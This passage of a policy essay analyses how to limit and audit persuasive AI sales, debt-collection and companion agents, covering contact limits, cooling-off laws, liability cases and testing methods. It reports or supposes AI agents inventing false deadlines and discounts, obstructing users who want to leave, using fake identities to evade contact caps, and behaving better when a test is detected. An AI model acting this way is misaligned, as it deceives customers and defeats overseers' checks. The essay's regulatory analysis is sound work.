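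The experiment doesn't show whether the effects of several openly persuasive conversations add up. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected data that could help. In the study, 770 Italians talked to the same AI model once a week for four weeks, for ten turns each time, about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. But everyone talked to an AI every week, so the data can't show how opinions would have changed without the conversations. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, and the researchers later excluded some of those, so many people may limit repeat contact themselves when they are free to leave.

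A simple calculation shows what repetition could do in the worst case. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of the shift remains a month later, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. With one conversation a month, the person's view would be 10 points from where it started after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. It would level off at

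10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points.

If conversations were ten months apart, about 14% of each one's effect would remain by the next, and the total would level off at about 11.6. So limiting repeat contact could prevent a fair amount of extra influence, but most of the effect would still come from the first conversation. The calculation probably overestimates what repetition adds, because later conversations would repeat many of the same arguments.

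### Pauses in bargaining

Loewenstein and colleagues' comparison of instant messaging with email suggests that time pressure can change the outcome of a negotiation even when the arguments stay the same.

Pauses can also help both sides. In *Silence is golden*, Curhan, Overbeck and colleagues (2022) tested whether silence in a negotiation intimidates the other side into making concessions or gives people time to think and find a deal that is better for both. In their first study, negotiations with more silences of at least three seconds also had larger joint gains. In the second, they told one or both negotiators to pause this way and joint gains rose, so silence seems to cause the improvement.

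Further studies found that people who paused thought more deliberately and were less likely to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Curhan told MIT Sloan that negotiators often feel they must answer a tricky question immediately to avoid looking weak.

These were negotiations between people, who were probably both thinking during the silence. A minimum delay on an AI agent's replies makes the person wait after answering, when they have nothing new to think about. A pause would be more useful between the agent's offer and the person's answer. In text, the person can usually take that pause unless the offer expires or the chat closes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, a conversation ended after four minutes without a message.

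A rule could protect this pause by requiring the agent to keep each offer open for a minimum time and to tell the person so. On the phone, the agent should also wait through silences, which the Chinese lender's AI callers often failed to do. For larger commitments, the rule could prevent the agent from accepting a "yes" until the next day. That would give the person time to check the terms, although it would annoy a customer who has already decided.

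### Limits already in law

Several laws already limit contact or let people leave an agreement. However, the time limits mostly cover AI companions, and the rules for sellers and debt collectors don't limit the conversation itself.

| Rule | Main limit | Does it cover an AI that sells or collects debts? |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures on human-like AI | Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Only if it offers ongoing emotional interaction |
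| California's companion chatbot law | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Not if it is only a customer service bot |
| New York's AI companion law | Reminder every three hours | Not if it only serves customers or describes the firm's products |
| US Regulation F | Seven calls in seven days about one debt | Yes, when it collects for another firm |
| US Cooling-Off Rule | Three business days to cancel | Not for sales made entirely online or by phone |
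| EU Consumer Rights Directive | 14 days to withdraw | Yes, for most online and phone purchases |
| EU rules on distance financial contracts | 14 days to withdraw, and a human on request | Yes, for new financial contracts |

**Companions.** Five government agencies jointly issued China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, as City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) also shows. They expressly exclude customer service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They therefore don't cover an ordinary sales agent, but they probably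 do cover a companion that uses the relationship to sell things.

China's final rules kept the draft's two-hour reminder, perhaps in a narrower form. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* described the draft version as an alert after two consecutive hours of use. Latham & Watkins list the final version among the steps a provider must take when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. The reminder tells users how long they have been talking but doesn't end the session. Only minors get time limits, as part of a special mode.

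The Chinese rules on leaving a conversation are stricter. Providers must offer an easy way out, such as a button, keyword or voice command, and stop promptly when someone uses it. They may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. Many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded in companion apps would probably break this rule, including "I want to say one more thing". But fines are low, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases, or twice that when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

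China is one of several jurisdictions that have recently regulated companion chatbots, as Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Under New York's law, in force since November 2025, chatbots must remind users of any age at least every three hours that they aren't communicating with a human, but don't have to suggest a break.

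Reminders every two or three hours suit a service that people use all evening. They would rarely appear in a sales, campaign or debt-collection conversation, since even an hour-long one would end before the first reminder. A useful limit on session time for a sales agent would have to be in minutes, and there is little evidence on how many.

American law limits how often debt collectors can call, whether the caller is a human or an AI. Under Regulation F, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a collector is presumed to break the law by calling someone more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt, or by calling again within seven days of a conversation about that debt. Collectors generally may not contact debtors before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the debtor's time zone. The same hours apply to telemarketers, but generally not to political campaigns.

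The cap of seven calls a week mainly prevents nuisance. It allows about 30 unanswered calls a month, more than the roughly 20 attempts per account that Zoey, Nutun's AI debt collector, seems to have made in South Africa. The required week between conversations limits persuasion more, since it allows only four or five conversations a month. But neither rule limits how long a conversation lasts or how many times the agent can ask for money during it.

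### Cooling-off periods and the right to a human

A cooling-off period lets people undo what an agent persuaded them to do. It should work best against influence that fades quickly, and much of AI's influence on attitudes fades within months. Nobody has measured how much remains after three or 14 days, the usual withdrawal periods, or whether regret about a purchase follows the same pattern.

The American Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their home or at a temporary location such as a hotel room. It was a response to pushy door-to-door selling, and doesn't cover sales made entirely online or by phone, where AI agents work. EU law covers most online and phone sales and gives consumers 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. Exceptions include goods made to order and hotel bookings for fixed dates.

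Since 19 June 2026, updated EU rules also apply to loans, insurance and other financial services sold at a distance. Consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw, or 30 for a personal pension. If they received the required information less than a day before signing, the firm must remind them of this right one to seven days after the contract. The reminder is well suited to fast sales by AI agents because it reaches customers after the conversation has ended. Firms that make these contracts through a website or app must also provide an online withdrawal function.

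When a firm uses an online tool such as a chatbot, consumers can ask to deal with a human before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards. A phone agent may not count as an online tool, and a payment plan for an existing debt may not count as a new financial contract. People dealing with an AI debt collector could therefore have neither the right to withdraw nor the right to a human.

Cooling-off periods rely on people changing their minds and then acting on it. In the persuasion condition of the book-selling experiment, only about one in six people who had kept their book gave it up after learning about the sponsorship and being asked again. Fewer would probably have reconsidered without the new information and a direct question.

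If the agreement took effect only after the person confirmed it the next day, someone who did nothing wouldn't be bound. This would protect people better than a right to withdraw, but a debtor who forgot to confirm would lose a plan that might have helped. It also wouldn't help in politics, because a voter can't withdraw a vote. A donor can cancel future monthly gifts, but may have no right to recover money already given.

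### What the limits would cost, and how agents could avoid them

A strict word limit can make an agent leave out things people need to know. An agent offering a debt repayment plan might write, "You would pay 500 rand on the 25th of each month until June. There is no fee. If you miss a payment, the plan ends and the full amount becomes due." That takes 31 words. In a 55-word message, it leaves 24 to explain how to dispute the debt and what the plan does to the person's credit record. If the agent can't fit everything, it will probably leave out information that might make the person hesitate.

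Regulators could exempt legally required information and answers to a person's own questions, so that the limit would apply only to what the agent volunteers. The agent could still invite questions that let it say more, but the person would at least have chosen to ask.

Length limits also restrict rational persuasion most, because facts take more space to explain than an appeal to guilt such as the six-word "Please don't leave, I need you!" When Costello and colleagues told the AI to argue against conspiracy theories without facts or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. A word limit on its own could therefore push agents towards pressure tactics, so it makes more sense together with a ban on those tactics.

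How much the lost information would matter depends on whether people can use it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could leave people better informed, but they also warn that a rapid stream of claims may make it hard to tell what matters. Someone who can't weigh 37 claims in 15 minutes may learn more from the best 12. However, participants reported learning less from the slowed AI.

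Session limits make most sense for companions, whose users may want to keep talking for hours. Sellers and campaigners are more likely to need limits on unprompted messages and on asking again after a refusal. For debt collectors, limits on repeat calls matter most because debtors can't choose another collector. Two AI agents bargaining with each other don't need time to think as people do, though a firm might want a pause before its agent signs.

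An agent can avoid most of these limits by spreading its contact over several messages, channels or identities. If a rule caps each message at 60 words, the agent can send five in a row, and if a rule caps calls, it can text. Regulation F's limit of seven calls in seven days doesn't apply to texts or emails, though other rules on harassment and convenient times still cover them. The limit also applies to each debt separately, so a collector with three of someone's debts could make 21 calls a week without exceeding it. Givzey's fundraising agents already contact the same donor through several channels. An agent could also use several identities, like the one that created fake accounts in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

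A rule that counted every contact from one deployer to one person, across all channels and debts, would close most of these gaps. Complying would take more work, since a firm's phone, text and email systems may keep separate records. The rule also wouldn't help someone contacted by five firms that each stay within their own limit.

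## Who must keep an agent within its limits, and how can that be checked?

Suppose a furniture maker hires a sales firm, which runs an AI agent inside a popular shopping app. A customer hesitates over a $900 sofa, and the agent writes that the price goes up at midnight. Nobody has planned a price rise, but the customer buys. Four organisations could have prevented this:

- The developer could have trained the model not to make things up when told to sell.
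- The deployer (the sales firm) could have given the agent a list of real offers and had ordinary software block any deadline that wasn't on it.
- The platform (the app) could have tested the agent before letting it talk to customers.
- The principal (the furniture maker) could have paid the sales firm for something other than sales alone, such as sales minus returns.

The deployer's fix probably takes the least effort. It works even when the model is unreliable, as a price bound does. The law also mostly puts responsibility on the firms closest to the customer.

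### Whose statement is it?

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrote that passengers could claim the airline's bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Air Canada then refused him a refund because its policy excluded claims made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

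Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany went further, holding that a chatbot's answers were the commercial acts of the beauty clinic that used it. The chatbot had told people that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not, and had offered to book an appointment. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its source material contained no such claim. In the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put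 online, the court noted that after the complaint the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. To the court, this showed that the clinic controlled the chatbot and could have taken the same precautions before launch.

The clinic also argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. A contractor had built the system, but the clinic was responsible for the contractor's work. The court gave permission to appeal, so the ruling may not be final. It did not decide whether a firm is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with leading questions.

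On this reasoning, the midnight deadline would be the seller's own false statement. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, similarly tells firms that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It also requires offers and price reductions to be genuine. The furniture maker therefore probably couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the sales firm.

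American courts had apparently not decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). California's AB 316, a 2025 law, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

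In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January 2026, when it dismissed a claim by a man named Liang. He had asked an AI model about a university, and it invented a campus. It then promised him compensation (100,000 yuan, according to the law firm Gowling WLG) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue, which he did. The court ruled that an AI can't make binding promises itself and that the developer hadn't authorised it to speak for the company, Sixth Tone reported. The ruling may have limited bearing on sales agents, because Liang was using a general-purpose assistant. A firm that puts an agent in its shop to close sales has plainly authorised it to say something on the firm's behalf.

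Developers can also speak to the public themselves. In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*). Schneier and Sanders welcome the ruling as the kind of accountability people need.

A business can be responsible for a false statement and still owe the customer nothing. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal measured the loss as the difference between the price paid and the market value. By that measure, the loss on the sofa is zero if it really was worth $900, even though the lie stopped the customer from comparing prices. This problem didn't arise in the German case, because the consumer organisation that sued didn't have to show that any customer had lost money. The clinic had to pay the costs of the lawsuit and €260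 for the organisation's warning letter, and each further violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

### When the agent makes the contract

An agent's mistakes can also harm the firm that uses it. *The Autopian*, citing a CBC News story, reports that a BMW dealership in Toronto used a chatbot called Quinn to bargain with a customer over his car. Quinn offered $27,162.79, called the customer's counteroffer of $28,000 reasonable, and urged him to come in and "lock in today at 3:30". A salesperson then phoned to withdraw the offer, saying that Quinn was an AI and had made a mistake.

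The usual legal question in such cases is apparent authority. If a firm's behaviour gives customers good reason to think someone can make deals for it, those deals can bind the firm even if it never gave permission. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this idea to a British shop whose chatbot reportedly invented an 80% discount for a customer, who then ordered goods worth over £8,000. The story comes from an anonymous Reddit post, so it's best treated as an illustration. The article argues that a business whose chatbot speaks for it should stand behind what the chatbot says.

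The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has proposed more detailed rules in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL published with a General Assembly resolution of December 2024. A model law has legal force only where a country adopts it. Its main provisions, in the text from UNCITRAL, work as follows:

1. A contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it.
2. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it.
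3. This remains true when the outcome was unexpected.
4. Under an optional article, the other side can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

The optional article would probably let the shop refuse the 80% discount, at least if the customer had spent an hour talking the chatbot into it. Quinn's offer is a harder case, because a customer can't easily tell a generous price for a used car from a mistaken one. The article also gives counterparts a reason not to trick agents into absurd deals.

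These rules determine whether the sofa contract exists and who the agent's words are attributed to. The model law leaves it to each country's rules on misleading statements whether the customer can cancel because of the false deadline. It adds only that using an automated system doesn't excuse anyone from obeying those rules.

### Can the customer go after the developer?

In England, a customer misled by an agent would probably have a stronger claim against the seller than against the company that trained the model. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts. According to the taskforce, a careless user of AI, or the developer of a narrowly targeted application, will often be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses by others.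 A firm that sells a ready-made agent for closing sales is therefore more likely to be liable than the laboratory whose model it uses.

Suing for deceit would be harder. The developer or the user must have intended the false statement or been reckless about its truth, and must also have intended someone to believe it. A court might find the sales firm reckless if it had only told the agent to "create urgency". Recklessness would be much clearer if the firm had read a month of logs full of false deadlines and changed nothing.

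The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks more promising at first because it covers software and can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although only three of the 27 member states had written it into national law by late summer.

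However, the directive doesn't help the sofa buyer. It covers death, injury, damaged property, lost data and medically recognised psychological harm. According to the preamble in the Council of the EU's version, purely economic loss, such as overpaying for a sofa or buying one in a hurry, should not by itself trigger liability. A debtor who became clinically depressed after an AI collector's threats might therefore have a claim if the software was defective, possibly against the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. A debtor who only paid the collector too much would have to use other laws.

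Platforms have more protection. Under EU law, a platform that only connects buyers with sellers is conditionally exempt from liability. It loses its exemption from liability under consumer law if it presents the deal in a way that would make an average customer think the product came from the platform itself or from a seller under its control. A shopping app therefore has a reason to show clearly whose agent is talking, but the exemption also gives it less reason to check whether that agent tells the truth.

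In practice, who pays most of the bill will depend on contracts between the firms. The furniture maker can require the sales firm to repay any fine, and the sales firm can ask the same of its software supplier. A large developer can usually refuse such terms, and a small deployer has to accept the developer's terms instead.

### What developers have undertaken

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. When a model reaches a level, the company must assess before release whether its safeguards are good enough. The experiments by Akbulut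 and colleagues are part of this work.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI rated several models as a medium risk for it. The new version tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" here means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

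That is defensible for a framework about catastrophes, because most measured effects of AI persuasion fade within months and nobody has shown that a chatbot can cause thousands of deaths by arguing. But it means OpenAI no longer has a threshold at which growing persuasive ability would automatically delay a release. Usage rules also work only if the company notices that customers are breaking them.

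The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sides with DeepMind by naming harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce if they sign. The other three are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. The code describes manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions long conversations and influence that people can't detect. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

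None of these documents was written for cases like the sofa. One false deadline is far below every threshold, and even a million might not count, because each customer loses little. The code comes closest to covering them, since a widely used model that invented deadlines in thousands of shops would affect a large population, but it would still be a stretch to call this strategic.

Usage policies, the terms under which developers let others use their models, are more relevant. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit deceit, scams, political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic banned campaign and lobbying material in general until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Neither company bans sales agents, so the general rule against deception is the one that matters for a seller.

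Such policies control politics more tightly than commerce. OpenAI, for example, blocked only the election version of El and Zou's training. A developer can also withdraw a deployer's access overnight, which no regulator can do. But it has to notice the violation first, and it doesn't know, for example, whether the price of a particular sofa goes up at midnight. These two companies' policies also don't cover firms that run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

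### Four ways to check

**Tests before release.** The CMA advises firms to test an agent before they use it and to correct what they find. Simulated customers make this cheap, and they can hesitate over a sofa thousands of times in a night. The main problem is rare failures. If an agent invents a deadline in a share p of its conversations, the chance that n tests catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

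A small test could easily miss a failure that affects many people. If an agent states a false deadline in one conversation per thousand, 200 test conversations have only an 18% chance of finding the problem, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. With a million conversations a month, that agent would state about a thousand false deadlines a month.

Simulated customers may also fail to push the agent as real ones do, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Tests with people are slower and more expensive, but they can show whether the agent changes decisions. This evidence matters for tactics that involve no false statements, such as the lukewarm descriptions in the book-selling experiment.

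A/B testing, which the CMA mentions, could make matters worse. In an A/B test, a firm gives two versions of an agent to different customers and compares the results. If the firm compares only sales, it may well keep the version that invents deadlines.

Complete conversation logs show what the agent told real customers, including rare failures. By comparing conversations, an inspector could find an agent that tells every customer there is only one sofa left. But the transcript of a single sofa sale can't show that a deadline was false, because a true one would look the same. The inspector would also need the shop's price records, the agent's instructions and the version of the model.

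Nobody can read a million conversations, so another AI would have to screen them. Suppose it catches 95% of false deadlines and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If a thousand of the million conversations contained a false deadline, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 9,990, so fewer than one in eleven flagged conversations would contain one. Checking the flagged deadlines against the price records should remove most of the false alarms, which is another reason to keep both kinds of record.

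Logging everything creates a considerable privacy risk. People tell these agents about their debts, illnesses and relatives, and a thief, a divorce lawyer or a curious employee could misuse the logs. The logs are also well suited to training more persuasive agents, as recordings of human sales calls already are. A rule that required complete logs without restricting their use might therefore make the agents it was meant to control more persuasive.

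The deployer could reduce the privacy risk by storing the logs separately from its sales data, forbidding training on them, and deleting them once the period for complaints is over. Many checks need only the agent's half of the conversation, such as whether it told the customer that an offer ended at midnight. Checking whether the customer had already refused three times would require the customer's half too.

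Customers should also get a copy. Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot, and the BMW customer had Quinn's messages on his phone. A person who dealt with a voice agent usually has no such record. When Air Canada failed to provide evidence about the discounted fare, the tribunal assumed that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. Courts could treat missing logs the same way. That would encourage firms to keep them, though a firm that had deleted them under a sensible privacy policy would have a good excuse.

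**Undercover test purchases.** An inspector who pretends to be a customer doesn't need the firm's cooperation. She can ask about the sofa, note the midnight deadline, and check the price again after it passes. Two inspectors with different profiles can test whether the agent treats poorer or older customers differently. EU law already lets consumer authorities make test purchases under a false identity. The German clinic's case depended on three plain questions to its chatbot that anyone could have asked.

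AI could make such checks much cheaper. The CMA has invested in AI agents to detect breaches of consumer law, according to a blog post that Shadow AI Watch quotes. But undercover shoppers are still poor at finding rare failures, for the same reason that small tests are. They also lack the years of purchase history that a shop may use to choose its tactics, and they can't easily pose as debtors, because a collector calls only people who owe money. An inspector who pushes too hard may also produce a failure that ordinary customers would never meet, an issue the court in Hamm left open.

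Customer complaints cost almost nothing to collect and come from real harm. They work best when a promise later fails, as Air Canada's did. Customers are less likely to notice a false deadline, because someone who buys before midnight has no reason to check the price the next morning. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent behaves well, but a sudden rise is worth investigating.

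| Check | Would it catch the false midnight deadline? | What it mainly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | Yes, if it is frequent | Rare failures and the reactions of real people |
| Tests with people | Yes, and they show whether it affects sales | Rare failures |
| Complete logs | Yes, together with the price records | Tone of voice, unless there is a recording |
| Test purchases | Yes, if the inspector returns after midnight | Rare failures, and tactics based on a customer's history |
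| Complaints | Only if a customer happens to look again | Anything that people don't notice |

Logs do best in this comparison, but the firm under suspicion keeps them. A regulator could check whether they are complete and accurate by making undercover test purchases and looking up those conversations in the firm's logs. If any are missing or altered, the rest of the logs are suspect too.

### What does holding back cost?

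Suppose two furniture shops each sell 100 sofas a week. If one starts inventing deadlines, it catches customers who would otherwise have compared prices, and sells 120 while its rival sells 80. The rival can win back the 20 sales by inventing deadlines too. Both then sell 100 again, but their customers no longer compare prices and more of them return their sofas. Neither shop gains from this, but a shop that stopped alone would lose sales.

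Individual lawsuits are unlikely to make deception unprofitable. If false deadlines bring a shop an extra $5 of profit in each of 100,000 conversations, it earns $500,000. If one customer in a thousand finds out and wins $800, the shop pays $80,000 and keeps $420,000. A regulator that catches one such shop in ten would have to fine it more than $5 million to make the tactic unprofitable. The CMA can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, so it could impose a fine that large only on shops with a turnover of more than $50 million. To deter smaller firms, it would have to catch a larger share of them.

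The strength of this pressure depends on the limit. A firm whose agent is honest, for example by avoiding false deadlines, may lose few sales, even if its managers believe otherwise. In the experiments by El and Zou and by Akbulut and colleagues, better results didn't always require more deception or manipulation. But strict limits on length and speed removed about 30% of an AI's persuasive effect in text, and no sales firm is likely to accept such limits while its competitors' agents can write as much as they like.

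### Common rules, or contract and reputation?

The case for letting contracts set an agent's limits is strongest when businesses deal with each other. A supplier that negotiates every year with the same retailer's agent can ask for a written limit on the agent's authority, a copy of the log, and a day to withdraw. It can also sell elsewhere. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for such contracts, though the European Law Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft. Firms can adjust such terms much faster than a parliament can change a law. But a very small supplier may have to sign whatever the retailer sends.

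Reputation can also protect consumers. The BMW dealership honoured Quinn's offer, but only after journalists took an interest, according to the OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026). Most people with a similar problem can't get press attention. Reputation also offers no protection when customers never discover a deception, such as a false deadline.

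Contracts between firms have a more basic weakness in consumer sales, which is that the buyer has no say in them. The developer, the sales firm and the furniture maker can divide the risk among themselves as they like, but their contracts don't account for the sofa buyer's losses unless the law makes one of the firms pay.

Applying the same rules to every firm has drawbacks. Storing logs and paying auditors costs Amazon little per sale but is expensive for a shop with ten employees, so strict duties could help the largest firms. The same word limit for every conversation would suit neither selling a sofa nor negotiating a debt repayment plan. If only honest firms obey a rule, they lose customers to firms that don't.

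There is therefore a good case for a common rule against lies that are easy to define and hard for the customer to discover, such as the false midnight deadline. Consumer law in the EU and Britain already forbids that lie, and the main gap is the lack of a reliable way to check for it. Requiring firms to keep price records and logs, and to show them to a regulator on request, would fill much of that gap without restricting how firms build their agents. Small shops could meet the requirement through their software supplier.

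The argument for length and speed limits is less settled. Competition makes firms unlikely to adopt them voluntarily, which favours a common rule, but nobody has yet tested how they would affect real sales. A regulator could start with a trial in one trade, such as debt collection.

Neither approach does much about a seller abroad who runs a free model and ignores regulators. That seller still has to reach customers through an app, phone network or payment service, and these are usually easier to find than the seller.
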